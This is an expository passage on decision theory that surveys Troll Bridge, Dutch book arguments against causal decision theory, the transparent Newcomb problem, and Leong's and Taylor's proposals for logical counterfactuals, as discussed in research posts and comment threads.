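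Demski doesn't object to the agent's decision not to cross, since a proof-based agent cannot prove that its own logic is consistent and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as though it could make PA inconsistent by walking forward, and that certainty looks wrong. Demski calls the problem "the real smoking lesion". In both cases, an agent may have a hidden internal fault that would harm it and also make it act in a certain way, and the agent avoids the act because the act would be a sign of the fault. A proof-based agent evaluates an action by adding it to what it knows and looking at what follows, as EDT does.

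### Agents that can weigh risks

Several readers expected a probabilistic agent to avoid the problem, because an agent 99% sure that its logic was consistent would give crossing a high expected value. Demski replied by adding a version for an agent that gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes. This agent follows a form of the chicken rule, crossing if it gives crossing probability zero and staying if it gives staying probability zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if the two are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

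Suppose again that the agent's logic proves P and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of anything proved, so it expects −10 from crossing. Crossing therefore did not look better than not crossing, and the agent must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. This again establishes □P → P, and Löb's theorem gives P.

This result is worse than the first because the agent could have taken a sensible gamble. Demski points out that the sizes of the payoffs hardly matter. If the explosion's payoff were only -0.000001, the agent would still give up the +10, because it is certain of the explosion and never weighs the two outcomes.

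The agent only has to believe the proofs it finds and eventually find this one; it does not need to know every logical truth. A commenter doubted that Löb's theorem applies to an agent with a limited proof search, since such a search can prove only finitely many things. Demski pointed to a bounded form of the theorem in work by Andrew Critch, but granted that it requires further assumptions because a limited search may miss the relevant proof.

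### Learning by crossing

Demski argues that random exploration does not solve the problem. He regards it as a close relative of the chicken rule, because weakening "take any action that you give probability zero" to "take any action that you give probability less than ε" gives a rule close to ε-exploration. Crossing by chance is also a dumb reason to cross, so in this version the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. If the agent has a proof that crossing is bad, it crosses only in those cases, and the argument works as before.

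*Troll Bridge* reports the same outcome for an exploring agent that uses logical induction, though it omits the proof of this result. The agent may cross safely for a long time, earning +10 on each ordinary crossing and apparently learning that the bridge is sound, but it eventually finds the proof that crossing is bad and stops.

Diffractor's *Passing Troll Bridge* examines this case with payoffs of 1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. If the market's probabilities jump to 1 as soon as something is proved, the agent probably does stop crossing. Standard logical induction appears to allow the same failure, though less obviously. Once a sentence has been proved, a trader who bets on it can't lose in any possible outcome, so the rules don't limit the bet. A single trader can then bet enough to outweigh all the others and determine what the agent does. The same loophole invalidates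 an earlier proof that different logical inductors can settle on different bills in the five-and-ten problem, although Diffractor suspects that a suitable order of proofs could still produce either result.

Diffractor proposed limiting how much each trader can bet at once. The market starts with one rich trader who keeps buying shares in a successful crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. Those shares pay a dollar except in the rare rounds when the agent explores, so traders who bet against the crossing tend to lose money. Standard results about gamblers who play at bad odds make it very likely that these traders can never catch up with the rich trader, but Diffractor did not prove it. If they can't, the agent keeps crossing and would disbelieve a proof that the bridge will explode.

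Diffractor calls the construction "horribly hacky". Demski later raised a more general difficulty with letting an agent's beliefs follow logic only loosely. By the usual standards, an agent's beliefs improve when they follow logic more closely, yet here that would make its decisions much worse. Those standards don't explain why the agent's beliefs should follow logic only loosely in this one case.

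For Demski, a real Troll Bridge problem must stop the agent from crossing whatever its starting beliefs, while leaving the impression that it could just cross and be fine. Ordinary reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error what brings reward, do not meet the first condition. A troll who punishes exploration may stop such a learner from ever discovering that the bridge is safe, but a learner that starts out optimistic crosses, and each success confirms its opinion. If the troll instead punished anyone without a record of safe crossings, the second condition would fail, because nobody could ever build up a record and refusing to cross would be reasonable.

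### Is the agent making a mistake?

Gurkenglas defended the proof-based agent by restating its reasoning in plain English. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so it has proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and the agent should not cross.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only bad players endanger their queens, that bad players would bungle the next four moves, and that the move is therefore bad. Gurkenglas replied that a weak player might be right to think this way. Demski agreed for cases where the player already has some reason to distrust the move, but not where the move looks bad only because the player predicts that whoever makes it will then play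 badly. He also accepted that the proof-based agent might be more like the player who is right to distrust the move. This defense does not apply to the probabilistic agent, because it could have crossed as a calculated risk.

Another commenter distinguished the agent's point of view from an observer's. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent itself, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would bring about. This is close to Eisenstat's diagnosis, and Demski agreed with it, but the commenter identified the kind of reasoning the agent needs without explaining how to do it. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory reject the distinction. They told Demski that the agent really controls whether PA is consistent, because PA would be inconsistent if the agent did something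 its code rules out. Demski considers this the crux. He dislikes that the agent expects disaster only because it expects disaster, and that it does badly as a result, though he doesn't find the idea of such control absurd in itself.

Stuart noticed that the proof depends on what the agent does when it can prove nothing useful. If it crosses by default, the argument fails. Demski replied that an agent's sanity should not depend on an arbitrary default, and that the troll can adapt by also blowing up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer seems to control PA, but it still rejects crossing for a circular reason. (Demski had not checked this variant in detail.)

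Another suggestion was for the agent to stop thinking before it reached the harmful proof, or to return to its earlier beliefs afterwards. Demski objected that EDT includes no rule for when to stop. The harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, when its estimates are least reliable. Returning to earlier beliefs is no safer. Suppose a predictor rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent realizes this at some point. An agent that realizes it and then erases the thought can still be punished, and no longer knows which action earns the reward.

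The same commenter argued that the troll could defeat almost any agent if "dumb" meant crossing despite a proof that crossing is bad. Demski thinks this definition begs the question, because the problem is meant to test whether such proofs are the right guide to action. He wants the troll to punish only reasoning that a theory's own defenders would call bad. That standard is fair, but it means there is no single version of Troll Bridge that every theory must pass.

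Proof-based agents need the chicken rule, or something with the same effect, to avoid spurious proofs in problems like the five-and-ten, but in Troll Bridge the rule makes a new harmful proof possible. Demski thought a full account of logical counterfactuals might solve the problem, or that the problem might be too hard.

### A bet against separate counterfactuals

An agent can cross the bridge if it has its own counterfactuals, which need not match its conditional beliefs. But in 2020 Demski argued that such an agent will lose money to a Dutch book, a series of bets that it accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. He uses "CDT" for any theory with its own notion of counterfactual, even if that notion isn't about physical causes.

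Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to taking some action. Its counterfactual estimate of the resulting utility is 10, but its estimate conditional on taking the action is 4. Before the agent decides, a bookmaker offers it a contract for 2. The contract pays 10 minus the resulting utility if the agent takes the action, and nothing otherwise. The agent bets according to its ordinary probabilities, so it values the contract at 1/2 × (10 − 4) = 3 and buys it. When the agent is about to decide, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 1. The agent now uses its counterfactual estimates, so it expects the contract to pay 0 whether or not it takes the action. It therefore sells, for a total loss of 1. If the conditional estimate is higher than the counterfactual one, the bookmaker reverses the bet.

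The bookmaker knows nothing that the agent doesn't know. But the argument requires the agent to give the action a probability above zero. Demski grants that an agent that is certain what it will do can disagree with EDT about every other action without losing anything. This exception is large in a debate about programs that can work out their own output, although he thinks realistic agents will seldom have such certainty.

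One commenter questioned the argument even for uncertain agents. If an agent takes its less favoured actions only through forced exploration, the commenter argued, it sells the contract when it is taking its favourite action. The contract is then worthless anyway, so the agent has no guaranteed loss. Demski replied that CDT is supposed to advise all agents, including those that explore, and that it would still advise them to accept the losing bets. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a related argument against CDT. It describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, then extends it to a Dutch book spread over time.

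### Equal in fact, different in a hypothetical

Troll Bridge counts against computing counterfactuals by conditioning, but the Dutch book argument opposes letting counterfactuals differ from conditionals. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021) proposes a way to satisfy both.

Eisenstat had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT in the wide sense. Demski long resisted the argument because he could not see what would make one logical counterfactual correct and another incorrect. He eventually realized that Eisenstat was not asking for such a standard. In probability theory, people may start from very different beliefs as long as each person's beliefs are coherent. Eisenstat thought counterfactuals might work the same way, with a few coherence rules and a great deal of freedom. One such rule is that a counterfactual about an action the agent takes must match what then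 happens. Eisenstat advocated a view of this kind for some time but then accepted the Dutch book argument, and the two came to favour counterfactuals that stay closer to conditional expectations.

Demski proposes that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal in real situations, but that the agent should not calculate one from the other. Suppose both expectations are +10 for crossing the bridge and 0 for staying. If PA proved P, the conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but the counterfactual one could remain at +10. The agent would then still cross because crossing looks best to it, which is not a dumb reason, and the bridge would hold. A proof of P therefore no longer makes P true, so Löb's theorem does not apply and the harmful proof never appears. Without it, the conditional expectation also stays at +10, and the bookmaker never finds a gap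 to exploit.

A troll could instead punish any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent that does not reason as EDT does, and EDT agents don't cross. No agent could then win, so refusing to cross would no longer look foolish.

The proposal explains how an agent could cross the bridge, but not where its counterfactuals should come from. Demski had not built such an agent. He wanted rules that would make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as the agent gained experience, without forcing it to revise its counterfactuals whenever it found a proof.

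A small version of Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor and prizes of $1 and $10, shows why this is hard. One hypothesis is that the boxes' contents do not depend on the agent's choice, so taking both boxes always brings $1 more. A rival hypothesis is that taking one box brings $10 and taking both brings $1. Suppose the agent mostly believes the first hypothesis but takes one box as an experiment and gets $10. It concludes that taking both would have brought $11. It cannot go back and check, so anyone who bet on the second hypothesis's figure of $1 has probably lost the money for good. Demski could not see how the agent would ever learn the second hypothesis, even though that hypothesis correctly predicts the result of whichever choice the agent actually makes.

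He considered conditional bets, so that the failed prediction about taking both boxes would cost nothing. But ordinary conditional bets in logical induction respond to proofs, which would bring back the Troll Bridge argument. He therefore needed conditional bets that keep their value even after someone proves that the condition leads to a bad result. He, Garrabrant and Eisenstat could not quickly work out how to build them. Such bets would also not follow the standard definition of conditional probability, even where the condition has a positive probability.

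A commenter objected that simply giving the agent a fixed belief that crossing is worth +10 is not a theory of counterfactuals, and that another agent could just as easily have a fixed belief that it is worth −10. Demski replied that he wanted a definition of rationality broad enough to permit crossing. He believed his approach had a good chance of settling what counterfactuals are, but not of solving every problem about how to use them. It does not make an agent updateless, so it leaves several problems unsolved, including Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

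## Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and Chris Leong's account

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. Box A holds $1,000, as before. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the agent would take only box B if it saw that box B was full. Otherwise, she leaves box B empty. The agent sees the million and must decide whether to take the $1,000 as well.

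A CDT agent takes both boxes, since its choice cannot empty box B. An EDT agent does the same if the predictor is even slightly fallible. It already knows what is in box B, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. Agents of either kind seldom see a full box, because the predictor usually foresees that they would take both. An FDT agent takes only box B. Schwarz explains that the visible million is irrelevant under FDT, which evaluates each choice by what the box would contain if FDT recommended that choice. If FDT recommended taking both boxes, the agent would probably end up with $1,000.

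Now suppose that the predictor never errs and the agent knows this. An agent who sees the million can work out that it will take one box, because otherwise box B would be empty. Two-boxing then has probability zero, so its conditional expected value is undefined. (The version of EDT that skips such acts takes one box because it has no other act to consider.) Only one act is consistent with the description of the problem, so the question of what the agent should do seems to have no content. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) tried to give it content without supposing anything impossible.

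### Consistent alternatives

Leong's method relies on what he calls "raw counterfactuals". A theorist constructs one by replacing parts of a causal model of the world so that the new model is consistent throughout. CDT changes only the act. Leong illustrates the difference with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If a player betrays, the CDT counterfactual in which that player cooperates keeps the whole history of someone who betrays and switches the act at the last moment.

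This shortcut is inconsistent but usually harmless, because some consistent history would normally have led to cooperation and the same result. Working out that history would take a lot of effort. The shortcut fails in Newcomb's problem because a history that leads to a different choice also contains a different prediction.

FDT changes the prediction too. But if f is the agent's decision function and x is what the agent observes, FDT still supposes that f(x) = b when in fact f(x) = a. Leong sees two ways to make sense of this. One is to derive consequences from the false equation while blocking the derivations that lead to nonsense, for example with the chicken rule. He calls this approach "paraconsistent", after logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The other, which he prefers, is to find a function f′ that resembles f but returns b for input x, and to replace f with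 f′ in every process that depends on f. The resulting world contains a different agent, but nothing impossible happens in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that swapping functions doesn't help the agent, because the predictor has modelled the very function that does the comparing. Leong sets this difficulty aside by starting with "external" problems, in which an observer outside the world asks which decision brings the most utility and can compare any agents. In a "reflective" problem, an agent that knows its own code asks about its own decision. It must therefore ask which decision is best for a utility maximizer, and often a utility maximizer could make only one decision.

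Viewed from outside, the original Newcomb's problem has two consistent alternatives, an agent who takes one box and an agent who takes two, and the agent who takes one does better. The transparent version has only one consistent alternative, because the description already says that the agent sees a full box.

### Forgetting the money

Leong's remedy for problems such as the transparent Newcomb problem is erasure, which means deliberately forgetting some facts so that several consistent alternatives become available.

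1. Forget which decision the agent will make.
2. Forget that box B is full, since with a perfect predictor this fact reveals the decision.
3. Consider the agents that are still possible. One-boxers see the million and leave with $1,000,000. Two-boxers see an empty box B and leave with $1,000.
4. Endorse one-boxing, because one-boxers get more.

This changes the problem slightly, because the comparison now covers whichever agent reaches the end, whatever it saw, and not just an agent that sees a million dollars.

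It also leaves unclear what the predictor predicts about a two-boxer, because she fills box B only if the agent would take one box on seeing it full, and a two-boxer can never see it full. Leong had dealt with this in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018), using Parfit's hitchhiker. In that problem, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift to town only if she predicts that the traveller will pay her on arrival. If the driver predicts perfectly, someone who never pays never reaches town, so asking what they would do there is asking about a contradiction. Allowing the driver to err once in 10,000 times would put a few non-payers in town, but an agent might reasonably treat a fallible driver differently from a perfect one.

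Leong solves this by distinguishing a situation from the input that represents it. One procedure converts the agent's observations into a label for a state of the world, and the agent's decision algorithm converts that label into an act. An algorithm that never pays can receive the label for "in town" and return "don't pay", even though no agent running it could be in town. The driver predicts that output. Similarly, the predictor in the transparent problem can predict what a two-boxer's algorithm returns for the input "box B is full". Leong later noticed that updateless decision theory (UDT) already did something very similar.

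In November 2019 Leong decided that "erasing" the sight of the money was a misleading description. He now preferred to relax the assumption that the agent sees a full box, and to assume instead that the agent either sees one or is simulated seeing one. A commenter thought that two-boxing had been consistent all along, and wrote a short program in which a simulated agent sees a full box and the real two-boxer finds an empty one. Leong did not dispute the program, but replied that treating it as a version of the problem needed more justification, because in the original wording "you" see a full box and there is no mention of a simulation. He thinks social convention, not mathematics, determines whether the relaxed problem is still the same one.

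Forgetting also gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. If the agent keeps the belief that it maximizes utility, it can only take the $10, so it has nothing to decide. Leong therefore has it forget everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p = 0, so it takes the $10 without needing to explore. The spurious proof relied on the agent's own code, which the agent has forgotten. Leong sees the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten its code.

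### Choosing what to forget

The agent still has to work out what to forget. In Garrabrant's variant of the five-and-ten problem, where the agent must match its twin to get anything, an agent that forgot its own code but remembered that its twin takes the $5 would conclude that taking the $10 would get it nothing. To avoid this, it must also forget what its twin does, but it can't know to do that unless it already knows that the two choices depend on the same function. Erasure therefore needs much the same information as the graph in FDT.

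Leong argues that such links depend partly on what each party knows. Suppose a predictor knows that two people, Ann and Bob (names added here), will each choose A if told either that the other will choose A or that the other will choose the same as they do. She tells Ann that Bob will choose A, and tells Bob that Ann will choose the same as he does. Ann can treat Bob's choice as fixed, while Bob should treat Ann's as depending on his own, although they are in the same world. If Leong is right, inspecting the physical world could not settle which choices are linked, because the answer also depends on whose knowledge the theorist starts from.

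Forgetting too much can also cause trouble. In another of Leong's examples, an agent that takes one box in the transparent problem then gets a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent that takes two gets a choice between nothing and $10 million. A utility maximizer should take both boxes, because it ends up with $10,001,000 instead of $1,002,000. But an agent that has forgotten it is a maximizer doesn't know what it would choose later, so it can't put a definite value on either option. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover the choice of boxes and both possible later choices. The agent can then safely forget that it is a maximizer, because each policy specifies what it does later.

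This gives the right answer, but UDT already compares whole policies. A reader asked how forgetting differs from an updateless approach. Leong replied in the comments on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that UDT needs someone to supply the links between choices, and that he was trying to explain where those links come from.

In October 2018 Shmi, who had questioned why an agent should think about acts it will not take, proposed the related view that logical counterfactuals are "low-res". Several acts stay open only when the agent is described coarsely, because a complete description leaves just one. Leong agrees that alternatives appear when we leave something out, but he wants to forget specific facts that don't affect the outcome, and he takes Shmi to be adding noise to the whole model. His example with the later choices supports him, since blurring everything equally would also blur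 the $10 million. But Shmi's version at least needs no list of facts to forget, and Leong has no general rule for writing one.

Demski pressed this point in the comments on Leong's post, writing that forgetting has "so many free parameters" that it hardly reduces the original problem. Leong replied that this is also true of broad approaches to ethics, such as virtue ethics, and that it was too early to expect more. He added that a rule for forgetting would be easier to justify than a rule for reasoning about contradictions, because the alternatives it produced would at least be consistent. Consistency is a real advantage but a weak test, because forgetting only one's own code in the twin problem also leaves a consistent set of alternatives, yet leads the agent to choose the wrong bill.

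Demski and Leong also disagreed about whether the agent or an outside observer should do the forgetting. Demski imagined a predictor who serves you only dishes she predicts you will eat. You should refuse any dish you dislike, even though its presence on the table shows that you are going to eat it, because she never serves a dish to someone who would refuse it. Erasure gives the same advice, since someone who forgets what is on the table can compare people who would eat the dish with people who would refuse it. But Leong saw this mainly as a way for an outside observer to judge whether an agent chose well. Demski wanted the agent to judge for itself, and he doubted that treating situations as inputs was enough, because an agent may learn what it will do from its own reasoning rather than from observation. Leong answered that the outside view is easier to understand and should come first.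 Demski worried that starting there would build in assumptions that an embedded agent would later have to discard.

### Taylor's two alternatives

In April 2020 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued against logical counterfactuals altogether. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A and confirms that A returns X, but it remembers feeling that it could have taken Y. In a world where it took Y with the same code, A would return both X and Y. Reasoning about such a world eventually reaches a contradiction, so Taylor thought a good theory of these worlds might be impossible. She offered two replacements, which she called counterfactual nonrealism and policy-dependent source code.

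According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before acting, the robot is uncertain what it will do, so it can look for ordinary logical implications of the form "if I take this action, then that will follow" and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. Once it knows that it took X, every implication that starts with "if I take Y" is trivially true, and so no longer useful. This makes it hard for one agent to assess another's decision, because an assessor who knows more may find that only one option was ever possible. The view is close to proof-based decision theory and shares its weaknesses. Taylor conceded that the view probably needs the chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge is a problem for approaches that use the rule.

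According to policy-dependent source code, a robot that would take Y on seeing code A cannot be running A. It must be running some other program, B, and would have seen B when it looked. The robot's mistake was to change its action while holding fixed what it had seen. Leong's diagnosis of the transparent boxes is similar, except that the agent sees money instead of code. Taylor drew a similar parallel, saying that learning "my source code is A" is much like learning that a predictor expects you to do whatever A does. Oddly, under her approach, what an agent sees early on can depend on what it would do later. The approach also requires a different past, in which the programmers wrote B.

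Demski thought that this could lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times and has always received 10 for going left. To consider going right, it must imagine a world in which its programming makes it go right despite that experience. Such a world might be unusual in other ways, and going right might pay 100 there. The agent could then go right for a reward that its actual world does not offer. Taylor replied that a logical counterfactual is stranger still, because the agent must imagine that going right maximizes its utility when going left obviously does. She found it easier to imagine that the agent isn't a perfect maximizer. Demski found her approach more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail on his example. His objection could also apply to Leong's raw counterfactuals, since they too need a consistent history that explains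 why the agent is running f′.

Another reader pointed out that nothing determines which program B should be. Taylor agreed, though she said that in most decision problems it doesn't matter. One commenter proposed changing A as little as possible, by replacing it with a program A′ that is exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation. The same rule could specify how similar Leong's f′ must be to f. It would also keep the imagined world close to the real one, which should make Demski's unusual worlds less of a problem.

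### Forgetting on Troll Bridge

Making the smallest change to the source code works poorly on Troll Bridge, where the payoff depends on why the agent crosses. Taylor noticed this problem with her own proposal, writing that many ways of changing the code, such as inserting special cases, are "stupid" and that a troll could punish them. For example, if a program never crosses bridges except when an added line makes it cross this one, it arguably crosses for a dumb reason.

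Leong suggests that forgetting might work wherever the reward depends only on an agent's outputs or on predictions of them. He would exclude a problem that rewards only agents who choose the first option in alphabetical order. He also counts some problems as fair when the reward depends on how long a program runs, provided some program can work out the best option and still collect the reward. He doesn't work through Troll Bridge, which lies outside the basic class.

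Forgetting does help with Demski's first version, in which the troll punishes crossing only if PA is inconsistent. If the agent forgets that it crosses only when it finds a proof, it can no longer infer from its crossing that PA is inconsistent. An agent that trusts PA then expects +10 and crosses.

The method has a problem when the troll also punishes crossing because of the chicken rule or exploration. The agent must then remember enough about its own reasoning to tell whether its reason for crossing would be dumb. But if f′ reasons just as Demski's agent does, his argument applies to f′ as well. Then f′ cannot cross for an acceptable reason unless its logic is inconsistent, so there is no consistent alternative in which it crosses safely. Leong says there is no decision problem if no erasure produces consistent alternatives. That would be an unsatisfying verdict on Troll Bridge, where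 the bridge looks safe and an agent that stays put misses a payoff of 10. The remaining option is to let f′ reason in some better way, but then the method presupposes the account of good reasoning about actions that it was meant to supply.

### Counterfactuals as something people construct

Leong soon became less strict about consistency. In September 2019 he withdrew his claim that other counterfactuals have meaning only insofar as they stand in for raw ones. He compared the question of what counterfactuals are to the old puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after its owners have replaced every plank. He argued that the universe contains no answer to either question because people construct both concepts, so it is better to ask which definitions are useful. Raw counterfactuals are especially useful because they answer the common question of which worlds are compatible with what one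 knows.

But an agent often can't tell which of its options are inconsistent until it has compared them, so it may need to assign values to inconsistent descriptions. Leong suggested treating such a description as a list of data. The list "the mouse is alive, the cat is alive, the cat is dead" logically implies that the mouse is dead, since a contradiction implies everything, but a program that merely looks up the mouse finds that it is alive. Leong admitted that he had no good explanation of why an agent should care which of these inconsistent lists has the highest value.

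By the start of 2022 Leong was arguing that counterfactuals make sense only from within counterfactual reasoning. Suppose people adopted the concept because it is useful. To show this, they would have to imagine using other concepts instead and a range of circumstances in which to compare them, and both steps already involve counterfactuals. Leong considered the objection that a concept may be needed for its own justification and still be understandable from outside. He replied that someone could manipulate the symbols without having the concept, but could not explain the procedure without saying things like "if you get this string, do that".

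Leong offered $1,000 for the best post on this idea, and in April the prize went to *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* (2022), by tailcalled. It argues that people invented counterfactuals but not causality. Organisms differ slightly in their DNA, and real causes and effects determine which of them survive, so selection favors creatures that reason causally. If so, creatures could come to reason about causes before anyone had a concept of counterfactuals. That would explain where the ability came from, but Leong's circle concerns how people justify and explain the concept of counterfactuals. The evolutionary account also fits his raw counterfactuals better than it fits FDT, because selection acts among slightly different organisms and never involves the same organism doing what it would not do.
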